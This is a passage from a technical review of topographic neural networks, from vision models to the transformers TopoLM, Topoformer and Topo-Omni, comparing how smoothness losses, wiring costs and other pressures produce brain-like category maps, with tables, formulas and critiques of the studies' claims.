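After training, the first layer of the All-TNNs had a smooth orientation map with pinwheels. The locally connected networks had a salt-and-pepper map, where preferred angles jump from one unit to the next. The two kinds of network differ only in $\alpha$, so natural images and separate weights are not enough to produce a smooth map. Larger $\alpha$ gave larger areas with similar preferred angles. The smooth map formed in the first few passes through the images, then changed little while accuracy kept rising. The bioRNNs also developed their spatial layout before they learned the task.

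In the last layer, units that distinguished faces, places or tools from the other two categories formed clusters. These networks learned from category labels, as Lee and DiCarlo's did, so they add to the evidence that category clusters do not require self-supervised learning. Lu and colleagues scored each unit's selectivity for a category with

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}|}{\text{mean}(\sigma_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

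where $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are the unit's average responses to images inside and outside the category, and the $\sigma$ terms describe how much the responses vary. To measure cluster size, they assigned every unit to the category with its highest score, even if that score was low. The formula also uses an absolute difference, so a unit that responds unusually weakly to faces would count as selective for them. A cluster in this analysis is thus a looser thing than a face patch in the brain.

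The loss trains both maps to be smooth, but it was less expected that the first layer would have more varied detectors near the centre than toward the edges. To measure variety, the researchers took the preferred angles within a small window on the sheet, sorted them into eight groups and calculated the entropy of the groups' shares, much as Sheeran and colleagues did for connection weights. Entropy is zero if all the units prefer the same angle and highest if the eight groups are equally common. In All-TNNs, entropy fell with distance from the centre, more steeply at higher $\alpha$, while in both control networks it was roughly constant.

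A difference between two neighbouring units adds the same amount to the smoothness loss anywhere on the sheet, so the images must be the reason detectors vary more in the centre. Photographers tend to place their subject in the middle, so differences between units improve classification most there. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained another All-TNN on images shifted 30 pixels down and 30 to the right, each a fifth of the image width. The area with varied detectors moved in the same direction.

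The shift left 36 per cent of each image blank. Units that receive only blank input have little to learn from the task, so some loss of variety at the upper left was inevitable. But the networks trained on the original images, which had no such blank area, still developed less variety toward the edges.

### Removing a quarter of the units

If uniform areas contain many units doing the same job, a network should be able to lose some of them. Lu and colleagues switched off a quarter of the first layer's units, in either the highest-entropy or the lowest-entropy areas. The table gives the accuracy before and after each lesion.

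| Network | Intact | Varied areas removed | Uniform areas removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 1$ | 34.5% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 10$ | 35.9% | 10.2% | 29.1% |
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 100$ | 35.7% | 10.1% | 24.5% |
| All-TNN trained on shifted images | 25.0% | 3.5% | 22.1% |
| Locally connected ($\alpha = 0$) | 37.0% | 32.1% | 25.7% |

In every All-TNN, removing areas with varied orientation preferences did far more damage than removing uniform ones. The orientation map therefore helps to predict which groups of units matter for classification, even though it is drawn without using the network's accuracy. The pattern was reversed in the locally connected networks, where the more uniform areas mattered more. Entropy was almost constant across these networks, so small differences determined which units were removed. Units far from the centre may have kept more of their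 random starting weights, which would give them varied angles but make them of little use. Low entropy therefore doesn't always mean that an area is unimportant, and anyone inferring importance from a map needs to check the rule with lesions in that kind of network.

Removing the uniform units at $\alpha = 10$ lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, almost a fifth of the network's total, so Lu and colleagues go too far in saying that these units can safely be removed. If uniform units were redundant, removing them should also do less harm as the maps become smoother, but the proportional loss rose from 12 per cent at $\alpha = 1$ to 31 per cent at $\alpha = 100$. Units with the same preferred angle may differ in other ways, such as the colours they respond to, which the entropy measure would miss. Removing randomly chosen units would have provided a useful baseline.

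The varied areas also receive the part of the image that usually contains the object, so removing them removes some of the network's information about that object. Moving the images does not show whether variety or location explains the loss, because the objects and the varied detectors move together. A better test would remove units evenly, for example every second unit in both kinds of area. Each place would then keep some of its detectors, and if those in the uniform areas are redundant, thinning them would cause only a small loss.

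The size of the effect may also depend on details of training. In an earlier version of the study, Lu and colleagues removed half of the units, and the lesion in uniform areas left 91 per cent of the intact accuracy. In the published version, the lesion in uniform areas removed only a quarter of the units but left 81 per cent at $\alpha = 10$. The earlier networks had trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training and so prepares a network for losing some.

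The researchers compare the lesioned network to V1, which has more neurons for the centre of gaze than for the edges of vision. The resemblance is limited because an All-TNN has the same number of units at every place until an experimenter removes some.

### Energy use

Accuracy gives no reason to prefer a smooth map, so Lu and colleagues looked for a benefit in energy. Their measure estimates what a network's activity would cost if its units were neurons:

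$$E = \tfrac{2}{3}\sum |W|\,|X| + \tfrac{1}{3}\sum |A|$$

The first sum covers the signals arriving at each unit, with weights $W$ and inputs $X$, and stands for the energy used at synapses. The second covers the units' activations $A$ and stands for the energy used in firing. Signals that cancel out still count toward the first sum, so a unit that receives +1 and −1 contributes 2 even though its total input is 0.

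After 35 passes through the training images, the convolutional networks used about ten times as much energy as the locally connected ones. The All-TNNs used 5 per cent less energy than the locally connected networks at $\alpha = 1$, 36 per cent less at $\alpha = 10$ and 63 per cent less at $\alpha = 100$. Training did not penalise activity in any of these networks, so the All-TNNs' saving is a side effect of smoothness.

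The energy estimate depends on the overall size of the weights, which weakens the comparison. Each layer of these networks ends by rescaling its activations to a standard range, so halving all the weights in a layer would halve its estimated energy but leave the network's answers essentially unchanged. Lu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks use more energy because they cannot specialise by place. Their weights may also grow larger, because each shared weight receives training updates from every place at once. Repeating the measurement with weights of equal overall size would show how much of the tenfold difference remains.

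The distribution of energy across the sheet does not have this problem, since a common factor cancels out. All-TNNs used relatively more energy at the centre of the image, and this difference grew with $\alpha$. The peak moved when the training images were shifted. The measure does not include connection length, so it provides no evidence that smooth maps save wiring.

### Where people recognise objects

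People recognise objects more easily in the places where those objects usually appear. A network with separate weights could learn such biases, and Lu and colleagues collected human data to test this. Thirty people saw 80 objects from 16 categories, including airplanes, cats and refrigerators, at each position in a 5 by 5 grid. Each object appeared for 40 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and the participant then chose one of the 16 category names. Averaging the answers gave an accuracy map for each category, showing how often people recognised it at each position.

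The networks classified 500 objects per category at the same positions. These objects could cover up to 3 by 3 cells of the grid, because the networks recognised smaller ones very poorly. The All-TNNs' advantage generally held when the researchers varied object size.

The researchers compared people and models in two ways. In the simpler comparison, they correlated the human and model accuracy maps for each category and averaged the results. A model can do well on this just by being more accurate at the centre, as people are. In the stricter comparison, they calculated how much the maps differed for each pair of categories, then correlated these 120 differences between people and models. This tests whether categories with similar maps in people also have similar maps in the model.

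| Network | Match of accuracy maps | Match of category differences |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| Locally connected | 0.235 | 0.081 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.292 | 0.070 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.306 | 0.185 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 100$ | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 10$, self-supervised | 0.271 | −0.014 |
| TDANN, trained with labels | 0.085 | −0.002 |
| TDANN, self-supervised | −0.077 | 0.112 |
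| Human consistency | 0.869 | 0.667 |

The last row is the estimated agreement between groups of people, the most one could expect from a model. At $\alpha = 10$, the All-TNN matched human accuracy maps three times as well as the convolutional network and human category differences nine times as well. The second ratio is inflated because the convolutional network's score was close to zero. The All-TNN's correlation was 35 per cent of the agreement between people for accuracy maps and 28 per cent for category differences.

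Giving up weight sharing produced about two-thirds of the improvement in matching accuracy maps, since the locally connected network already reached 0.235. Smoothness contributed more to the match of category differences, accounting for 0.104 of the 0.165 gained. This is the study's best evidence that a smooth layout affects behaviour and not just the look of the map. However, category differences are an imperfect measure of category-specific biases. Lu and colleagues argue that a bias toward the centre would affect all 120 differences equally and so drop out, but this holds only if the bias is equally strong in every category. If it is stronger for cats than for airplanes, some of it remains in the differences.

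The low scores of the TDANNs are also hard to interpret, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because those networks had a different architecture and different training photographs. The photographs clearly matter, since an All-TNN trained on the shifted images matched people significantly less well than the others. In the earlier version, Lu and colleagues compared the accuracy maps with how often each kind of object appears at each position in a large set of photographs. The correlation was 0.56 for people, 0.45 for All-TNNs and 0.23 for convolutional networks.

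A brain-like map did not guarantee human-like behaviour. The self-supervised All-TNNs developed orientation and category maps much like those of the label-trained networks and matched human accuracy maps nearly as well, but their match with human category differences was about zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that heavy cropping may have disrupted the link between an object and its usual position, or that the networks needed category labels while learning their weights. Training with milder crops would help distinguish these explanations.

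## Is a smoothness loss needed to explain category patches?

TDANNs and All-TNNs train neighbouring units to be alike, and both develop category patches. Other models develop patches without a smoothness loss. Some shorten the connections between units or let neighbouring units influence one another directly. Others arrange the features of an already trained network, or assume from the start that nearby units are active together. The presence of patches alone therefore cannot show which of these pressures shaped the brain.

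### A wiring cost with excitatory connections

*A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2022) tested whether a wiring cost could produce patches. Its interactive topographic network begins with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on faces, objects and scenes. The ResNet-50 turns each photograph into a list of features, which pass through three layers that represent successive areas of IT cortex, each on a 32 by 32 grid. The output units then classify the photograph into one of 300 categories: 100 people's faces, 100 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene.

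The penalty adapts the one that Jacobs and Jordan used in 1992:

$$L_w = \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2\,\frac{w_{ij}^2}{1+w_{ij}^2}$$

The wiring penalty covers connections within the three layers and between them. The layers' grids share one set of coordinates, so two units at the same position in successive layers are zero distance apart. Doubling the length of a connection quadruples its penalty. The penalty also depends on the connection's weight, through a fraction that is 0.5 for a weight of 1 and 0.9 for a weight of 3, and levels off below 1. A long connection that the task requires can therefore become very strong with little added penalty.

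The full model also restricts the sign of the connections to match biology. A neuron generally either excites or inhibits all the neurons it connects to, and mainly excitatory neurons carry signals between cortical areas. Each layer of the model therefore has one sheet of excitatory units and one of inhibitory units, and only the excitatory units send signals to the next layer.

After training, units selective for faces, objects and scenes formed clusters at roughly corresponding positions in all three layers. The similarity between two units' responses fell with the distance between them, as it does in macaque IT cortex, although the loss had no term for this. Switching off the 20% of units in the last layer centred on the face cluster impaired face recognition most, but also impaired object and scene recognition.

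To find out which features mattered, Blauch and colleagues trained seven versions of the network. They varied the sign restrictions and whether the network had learned lateral connections, which link units in the same layer. For each version, they tried a range of penalty strengths and kept the one that gave the strongest topography.

| Restriction on sign | Lateral connections | Topography |
|---|---|---|
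| None | With and without | Weak |
| Separate excitatory and inhibitory units | With and without | Somewhat stronger |
| Only excitatory connections between layers | With and without | Strong |
| Both restrictions | With | Strong |

The wiring cost alone was not enough, even at its best setting, but adding the excitatory restriction between layers matched the full model. Topography emerged without lateral connections, although networks without them were more than 4 percentage points less accurate.

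The sign of the weights affects how similarly neighbouring units respond. Suppose neighbours A and B both receive input from units P and Q, whose activations are independent and have equal variance. If weights can be negative, A can compute P − Q while B computes Q − P, so their correlation is −1 even though they use the same short wires. If all weights must be positive, A might compute 0.9P + 0.1Q and B might compute 0.1P + 0.9Q, for a correlation of 0.22. No choice of positive weights can make this correlation negative. Short excitatory connections therefore act as a mild smoothness pressure, without setting a target for how similar neighbours should be.

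The model also needs something to keep its units from all becoming alike. The task does part of this, and so does layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity to a fixed average and spread. This makes units compete, because when some become more active, others become less active relative to them. Most versions without layer normalisation were too unstable to train, and the rest had weaker topography. The successful model therefore combined short connections, excitation and competition.

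Patches saved wiring in these networks. At the same penalty strength, the versions with clear clusters had the lowest wiring cost. This is more direct evidence than the TDANN's shorter fibres, which were hypothetical connections that researchers added after training. In the full model, a tenfold increase in the penalty lowered accuracy by only about 0.4 per cent in relative terms.

The choice of training images also helped produce the patches. The faces, objects and scenes came from three separate collections of photographs, with 100 categories each. In the last layer, the strongest pattern of variation mostly separated faces from scenes, and the next one separated objects from both. The images thus formed three distinct groups, and the constraints on connections gave each group its own region.

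### Direct links between neighbours

Lateral connections can also produce a layout without a spatial term in the loss. Truong and Hasson describe a 2024 model by Qian and colleagues that blends neighbouring convolutional filters and develops cortex-like patterns.

Blending makes neighbouring units respond alike. If two units would otherwise respond independently and with equal variance, and each adds half of the other's response to its own, their responses have a correlation of 0.8. The architecture therefore produces smoothness before training begins, though training still determines which features end up side by side.

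Local connectivity seems to produce patches only when something also makes the influence between neighbours, or the input they share, mostly positive. Without sign restrictions, the interactive topographic network developed only weak topography, despite having a wiring cost and lateral connections. Its lateral weights could be negative, so neighbours could suppress each other, whereas blending implies a positive influence.

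### Arranging the features of a trained network

Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, added a spatial layout to a trained AlexNet without changing its weights. They used 50,000 photographs to fit a self-organizing map to the network's penultimate layer, which represents each image as 4,096 numbers. The map had 400 units on a 20 by 20 grid, each with 4,096 weights.

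If $c$ is the unit that best matches the input $x$, the standard rule changes the weights $w_j$ of every unit $j$ as follows:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\, e^{-d_{jc}^2/2s^2}\,(x - w_j)$$

Here $d_{jc}$ is the distance between units $j$ and $c$ on the grid, $s$ is the width of the neighbourhood, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose three units with one weight each lie in a row, spaced a distance of 1 apart. The input is 0.8, $\eta$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 1. Unit 1 is the best match.

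| Unit | Weight before | Neighbourhood factor | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

Unit 3 started closer to the input than unit 2, but unit 2 moved nine times as far because it is next to the best-matching unit.

The finished map had separate clusters for faces and scenes. It also had large zones that responded more to animals or to inanimate objects, and others that responded more to things that are big or small in real life. The most face-selective units were mainly in the animal zone and the most scene-selective ones mainly in the object zone, as in the human brain. Maps fitted to raw pixels or to the same layer of an untrained AlexNet lacked the large zones, so a smooth projection is not enough to produce them. The features must already separate these groups.

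The separation also appeared when Doshi and Konkle used distorted images that keep an object's texture and coarse form but that people cannot identify. The preference maps for these images closely matched those for the originals, with correlations of 0.93 for animals versus objects and 0.85 for big versus small. The zones may therefore reflect differences in texture and form that tend to accompany these categories.

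Unlike human cortex, the map had a cluster for cars and no distinct region for bodies. It also had separate zones for big and small animals, whereas human cortex has one zone for animals of all sizes. AlexNet's features showed the same division before the mapping, so this mismatch comes from the features, not the projection.

These results show that patches can appear even when a network learns its features without any spatial pressure. The algorithm still encourages smoothness, because its neighbourhood factor pulls adjacent units toward the same inputs, so the results do not show that patches can appear without smoothness. Doshi and Konkle do not present the algorithm as a model of how cortex develops. A projection added after the features are learned also cannot explain why a layout would change behaviour, as smoothness appeared to do in the networks that Lu and colleagues compared with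 people.

### Grouping in the prior

Keller, Gao and Welling (2021), in *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, build the grouping into the model's assumptions about activity. A variational autoencoder converts each input into activations and reconstructs the input from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the activations close to a distribution chosen in advance, called the prior.

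The usual prior treats all units as independent. In the topographic version, the activation of unit $i$ is

$$t_i = \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sum_j W_{ij}\,u_j}}$$

where $z_i$ belongs to unit $i$ alone, $\mu$ is a learned constant, and the sum adds up values $u_j$ from positions near unit $i$. Adjacent units share most of the terms in their sums. If the total falls from 4 to 1 for two neighbours, both of their activations double in size.

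Under this prior, neighbouring units tend to be strongly active for the same images, but their activations can have opposite signs. The sizes of their activations are correlated even if the ordinary correlation between them is zero. Keller and colleagues argue that their model and the TDANN both rely on local correlation, but the prior requires a looser form of it than the TDANN's spatial loss does.

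The model had a 64 by 64 grid of units and learned from ImageNet photographs and a collection of faces. It developed clusters for faces, bodies and places, and the face and body clusters overlapped, as they do in the brain. The face cluster was similar in size and density to that of a TDANN trained for comparison. Keller and colleagues trained the topographic layer without category labels, but its input came from a pretrained AlexNet, which normally learns from labels. The result therefore does not show that these clusters can form without labels at any stage of training.

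Keller and colleagues explain the patches through efficient coding, the idea that a good description of the world avoids repeating information. An ordinary efficient code makes units as independent as possible, and the topographic prior describes the dependence that remains. This could explain why some units form groups, but another reason, such as saving wire, is needed to explain why the members of a group should be close together. If the researchers scattered the units over the grid but kept each unit's partners in the sum, the model would describe the images equally well.

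### What networks without a layout already contain

Ordinary networks contain units that prefer particular categories. When Keller and colleagues displayed the units of a standard AlexNet on a grid, they found face-selective units scattered at random. They also cite Dobs and colleagues, who found that the later layers of convolutional networks contain largely separate sets of detectors for faces and objects. Switching off the detectors for one had little effect on recognising the other. Specialisation can therefore come from the images and the task, while a spatial pressure gathers the specialised units together.

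The position of things in photographs can also resemble an organisation found in the brain. In *Emergence of Visual Center-Periphery Spatial Organization in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mohsenzadeh, Mullin and colleagues (2020) compared an AlexNet trained on objects and places with fMRI scans of 15 people viewing 156 images. For each position in the image, they measured how much the detectors' activations differed between every pair of images, then correlated these differences with those in several brain regions.

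The fusiform gyrus, which contains a face patch, best matched detectors near the centre of the image. The parahippocampal cortex, which responds strongly to places, matched detectors near the edges in the first layer, but by the fifth layer its matches were spread across the image. In people, the fusiform region favours the centre of gaze and the parahippocampal region favours the periphery.

Because of weight sharing, any difference between centre and edges must come from the photographs, apart from small border effects. Photographs tend to show faces in the middle and backgrounds around them. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues point out that testing whether units also learn different preferences would require a network without shared weights. Their map also shows positions in the image, not on a cortical sheet, so it provides no evidence that such preferences produce patches.

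*Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* describes a kind of organisation that may not come from images. In the left lateral visual cortex of 18 people, areas responding to hands partly overlapped with areas responding to tools, although hands and tools differ in shape and only hands are animate. The TDANNs did not reproduce this, but their spatial loss may not be the reason, because two ordinary ResNet-50s also had no action-based organisation, even though one was trained to recognise actions from a video dataset. In all the networks, the main division was between body parts and inanimate objects.

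The failure to group hands with tools therefore seems to come from the features rather than the layout. If the features do not group them, a smoother sheet or shorter wires probably will not either. However, the test used still images, and a network that learns from moving scenes or controls a body might develop different features.

### What the explanations have in common

A smoothness loss is not necessary to produce category patches, but all the successful models have some pressure that makes neighbouring units alike. This pressure can come from a smoothness loss, short excitatory connections, lateral blending, a neighbourhood rule or a prior. The models also have features that separate the categories, and they need something that keeps distant units different, such as the task, competition or having to reconstruct the image.

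Several observations therefore cannot distinguish between the explanations. The table compares the predictions of a wiring cost, a smoothness loss, positive local connections and a projection of learned features.

| Observation | Explanations that predict it |
|---|---|
| Patches for faces and places | All four |
| Similarity of responses falls with distance | All four, though some models are trained directly for it |
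| Monkeys raised without seeing faces lack face patches | All four, because each depends on visual experience |
| Patches at corresponding positions in successive areas | Wiring cost between areas |
| Patches at the same position in different people | Wiring cost on connections to earlier areas |
| Overlap of hand and tool areas | None so far |

Blauch and colleagues cite evidence from monkeys which suggests that face patches need experience of faces to develop. Similarly, the patch for written words does not form in people who have never learned to read. Neither finding is evidence for wiring over smoothness as the explanation for these patches.

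The alignment of patches between successive areas is somewhat more informative. In the interactive topographic network, the penalty on connections between layers produces this alignment because units at corresponding positions have the shortest links. A self-organizing map fitted to one layer does not predict alignment with other layers. But an early TDANN study also reported connected face patches across layers, so alignment does not establish that wiring is the cause.

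Comparing the published models' patches does not settle the question either. The TDANN came closer to the human number of patches than the interactive topographic network did, but the two networks also differ in architecture, task and training images, so the difference in spatial pressure may not be the reason.

### Why patches lie in the same place in everyone

In most of these models, the position of each patch is random, whereas face and place patches are in consistent positions across people. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025), in *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision*, tested whether connections from earlier visual areas could determine these positions. They penalised long connections from an earlier layer, whose units they arranged by distance from the centre of the image. They also showed the model scenes at larger sizes than faces and objects, to imitate how people usually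 see them.

In all eight networks the researchers trained, face units lay near inputs from the centre of the image and scene units lay near inputs from the periphery, matching the order in human cortex. When they removed the additional wiring cost, the patches remained but their arrangement varied between networks. In this model, local pressures produce the patches, and longer connections determine their location.

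Viewing size does not explain the whole arrangement. Faces and objects appeared at the same range of sizes, but faces ended up in the most central strip and objects in the strip between faces and scenes. This order may be due to the features, for instance if objects have more in common with scenes than faces do.

Connections to non-visual brain areas may also matter. Blauch and colleagues cite evidence that some category-selective organisation persists in people without visual input, which a projection of image features cannot explain. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* concludes that the visual cortex of blind people is shaped both by organisation retained from early development and by altered experience. Image structure is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of category patches, even if it is enough to produce them in a model.

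### An experiment to separate wiring from smoothness

Wiring cost and smoothness lead to the same predictions as long as units with similar responses are the ones exchanging signals. Distinguishing them requires a task in which units with different responses must exchange signals. None of these studies deliberately used such a task.

A network could learn to pair particular faces with particular houses, then judge whether a face and a house shown together match. Researchers could train two versions with the same fixed input features and the same grid, one with a wiring cost and excitatory connections and the other with a smoothness loss on responses. The wiring cost should draw face units toward the house units they exchange signals with, perhaps along a shared border. The smoothness loss should do this only if the two groups' responses become similar. A self-organizing map fitted to the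 fixed input features would have the same layout whichever pairs the network learned.

The researchers would also have to measure the units' responses after training. Learning a pair might cause a face unit to respond to the associated house, and both theories would then predict that the two groups move together. The same problem arises with the brain areas that respond to hands and tools. The action study suggests that these areas may overlap because people often see hands and tools together or learn to use them together. Either kind of experience could make the neurons respond alike as well as increase communication between them.

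## Can transformers be given a spatial layout?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are many models of images and sound. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as words, patches of an image or short slices of sound, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack computes something from this list and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. A layer consists of attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In attention, each token produces three more lists, called the query, the key and the value. The better token A's query matches token B's key, the more of B's value goes to A. The MLP processes each token separately. Every number in these lists is the activation of a unit, so a designer can lay out any of the lists as a sheet. For example, a list of 784 numbers fills a 28 by 28 grid. The same units process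 every token, so one sheet per layer is enough however long the input is.

The reordering argument applies to these sheets too, since reordering the units of the queries and keys in the same way leaves every match between them unchanged. A meaningful layout again needs an added pressure on the connections or the responses.

### Local connections inside attention

Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2024), in *Topoformer*, changed the connections. An ordinary transformer multiplies a query $q$ by a key $k$, unit by unit, and adds up the products. A Topoformer puts a table $M$ of ones and zeros between them:

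$$\text{match} = q\,M\,k^{\top}$$

Each key unit is now multiplied by the sum of all the query units within a small circle around its position. If a circle holds two query units with activations of 1 and 1, the sum is 2. If their activations are 1 and −1, the sum is 0, the same as if both were inactive. Summing preserves the activity neighbours share but tends to cancel their differences, so training favours queries that vary smoothly across the sheet. The pooling also loses information, and accuracy fell as the circles grew.

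The Topoformer also restricts the output weights, which mix the units after attention, so that each links only nearby units. Binhuraib and colleagues found that they had to start training with large positive weights to get a clear layout. This fits the earlier result from the interactive topographic network, where short connections produced strong patches only if the connections between layers were excitatory.

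A small test separated the two effects, using one layer of 400 units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With pooled queries alone, the queries and keys developed smooth maps, and accuracy was 81 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for an ordinary transformer. Adding local output weights extended the maps to the values and the outputs of attention, but accuracy dropped to 75 per cent.

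Binhuraib and colleagues then trained a 16-layer model to fill in missing words. Attention usually runs as several parallel copies, called heads, but they used only one so that each layer would have a single map. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the Topoformer scored 75.3, an ordinary model with one head scored 76.9, and an ordinary model with several heads scored 78.1. Using a single head therefore lowered the score by 1.2 points, and the local connections lowered it by another 1.6.

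The researchers interpreted the maps by comparing responses to pairs of sentence types, with 38 sentences of each type. Sentences about living and non-living things activated different parts of the sheet to different degrees, as did concrete and abstract sentences. The maps were much fainter for pairs that differed in a single word, such as "The authors that hurt the senator are good" and the same sentence with "is" in place of "are". The strong maps may partly reflect differences in vocabulary, since the living and non-living sentences had few words in common. Even for those sentences, the average activity across the sheet was nearly the same for both types, and the maps show small deviations from that average. A classifier could tell the sentence types apart about as well from the scattered units of the ordinary one-head model as from the sheet.

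The comparison with the brain used fMRI scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. It covered the language network, the areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of invented words. From 80 per cent of the sentences, the researchers extracted ten pairs of activity patterns that varied together, one in the model and one in the brain. The first two pairs generally still matched on the remaining sentences. The match was better than for brain areas outside the language network or for an untrained Topoformer, so it is related to language. But it did not depend on the layout, because an ordinary transformer matched the brain too. The layout only allowed the model's pattern in each pair to be drawn as a smooth map.

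Binhuraib and colleagues hoped that such maps would make language models easier to understand, but caution that the dimensions of organisation were "not easily interpreted" in either the model or the brain. Many units help represent several concepts at once, and arranging them smoothly does not separate those concepts.

### A smoothness loss for language

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) left all the connections in place and added the TDANN's spatial loss, which is low when nearby units have correlated responses. Each of the model's 12 layers has two sheets, one for the attention output and one for the MLP output. The model was trained to predict the next word on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. A control had the same design and training but no spatial loss.

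The residual stream carries each layer's output forward, so the model could learn one map and repeat it in every layer. Rathi and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the units' positions differently in each layer. Without the shuffling, the same pattern appeared throughout the network.

To measure clustering, they used Moran's $I$, a score from geography:

$$I = \frac{N}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

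Here $x_i$ is the value at unit $i$, for example how strongly it prefers verbs to nouns, and $\bar{x}$ is the average over all $N$ units. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if units $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of these weights. Four units in a row with the values 1, 1, −1, −1 have an $I$ of 0.33. In the order 1, −1, 1, −1, all neighbours have opposite values, so $I$ is −1. $I$ is close to 1 for a long row with all the positive values at one end, and close to 0 for a random arrangement.

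The brain data came from 22 people who heard pairs of verbs or pairs of nouns and judged how similar the words were. Because fMRI averages over many neurons, Rathi and colleagues also measured the models' activity after blurring it. The table includes the pretrained Topoformer for comparison.

| | Moran's $I$, single units | Moran's $I$, blurred as in fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Control without spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
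| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Topoformer | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Human cortex | – | 0.96 |

The spatial loss clearly increased clustering, but so did the blurring, which raised the control's score more than halfway to the human score even though the control has no layout. A high score after blurring is therefore weak evidence of brain-like organisation unless the control's score is much lower.

A high $I$ does not require real selectivity either. The Topoformer scores above TopoLM in the table, yet only about a tenth of its units had a statistically significant preference for verbs or nouns. Neighbours with similar responses also share chance fluctuations, which makes even a map of noise look smooth. Rathi and colleagues therefore also computed island Moran's $I$, which covers only connected groups of significant units. On this measure, computed on single units, TopoLM scored 0.52 and the Topoformer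 −0.51.

TopoLM's result on word meaning is more informative than its overall smoothness, because nothing in the loss refers to word meaning. An earlier brain study found separate responses to verbs and nouns for concrete words, such as "knit" and "goose", but not for abstract ones, such as "heal" and "clue". With the same words, TopoLM's verb–noun map had an $I$ of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract words, while the control was near 0.1 for both. The comparison with people is only qualitative, because Rathi and colleagues did not have the earlier study's scans.

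TopoLM also developed clusters that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of invented words, and most of these clusters responded similarly to one another, as the areas of the human language network do. But unlike the human areas, they did not respond more strongly to sentences than to scrambled lists of real words. The control model had the same problem, so the cause is probably what transformers learn rather than the layout.

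TopoLM was worse than the control at judging grammar and predicting the next token, so Rathi and colleagues are too generous in describing the loss in performance as virtually nil. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, TopoLM scored 0.71 and the control 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5, so TopoLM lost about a fifth of the control's margin over chance. In next-token prediction, the task it was trained on, TopoLM gave the correct token a probability about 10 per cent lower on average. It did better on GLUE, scoring 0.68 to the control's 0.65, and predicted brain activity about equally well, scoring 0.78 to the control's 0.80.

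### One sheet for seeing, hearing and language

In both of these models, each layer has its own separate map. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, put a whole model on one continuous sheet. They adapted an existing model, Qwen2.5-Omni, instead of training a new one, and called the result Topo-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni accepts text, images, sound and video. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), separate encoders process visual and audio input and pass the results to a large language model. Topo-Omni uses a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni with 32 layers for vision, 32 for sound and 36 for language.

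After each layer, a table of weights $W_l$ projects the layer's output $h$ onto the sheet, and its pseudo-inverse $W_l^{+}$ projects the result back into the residual stream:

$$s = W_l\,h, \qquad h' = W_l^{+}\,s$$

The sheet, whose activity is $s$, has as many units as $h$ has entries. $W_l$ initially leaves $h$ almost unchanged, and training then adjusts $W_l$. AlKhamissi and colleagues joined the layers' sheets in order, placed vision and sound side by side, and put language on top. The large-scale arrangement of the senses is therefore a design choice. The sound region's lack of response to pictures also results from the design, since the sound encoder never receives any.

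The spatial loss is half the TDANN's loss. At each training step, the researchers averaged it over 100 randomly placed neighbourhoods on the sheet. A neighbourhood can cross the border between two layers, or between vision and language, so the loss covers the whole sheet although it never compares units that are far apart. To preserve the model's abilities, they had the original Qwen model describe 4,364 videos and trained Topo-Omni to reproduce the descriptions.

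The projection can make the sheet smooth without changing what the model computes. Suppose two numbers in $h$, P and Q, are independent and have equal variance. The projection could give neighbouring sheet units the activations A = P + 0.5Q and B = 0.5P + Q, which have a correlation of 0.8. Projecting back recovers P as (A − 0.5B)/0.75 and Q as (B − 0.5A)/0.75. As long as $W_l$ is invertible, $h'$ equals $h$ and the next layer receives the same input as it would without the sheet. Training also adjusted the model itself, but the spatial loss could fall substantially through changes in $W_l$ alone.

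### What the sheet contains

AlKhamissi and colleagues searched the sheet with the kinds of contrast neuroscientists use to find specialised areas in people. They found clusters for all the categories in the table. As for the All-TNNs, the selectivity score $d'$ is the difference in average response relative to the spread. The last column converts $d'$ to the share of random pairs in which the preferred stimulus would get the larger response, if responses follow bell curves of equal width.

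| Preferred stimuli | $d'$ | Larger response to preferred stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences (over invented words) | 1.39 | 84% |
| Arithmetic (over stories) | 0.54 | 65% |
| Faces | 0.36 | 60% |
| Scenes | 0.21 | 56% |
| Bodies | 0.21 | 56% |
| Written words | 0.19 | 55% |
| False beliefs (over false photographs) | 0.15 | 54% |
| Objects | 0.14 | 54% |

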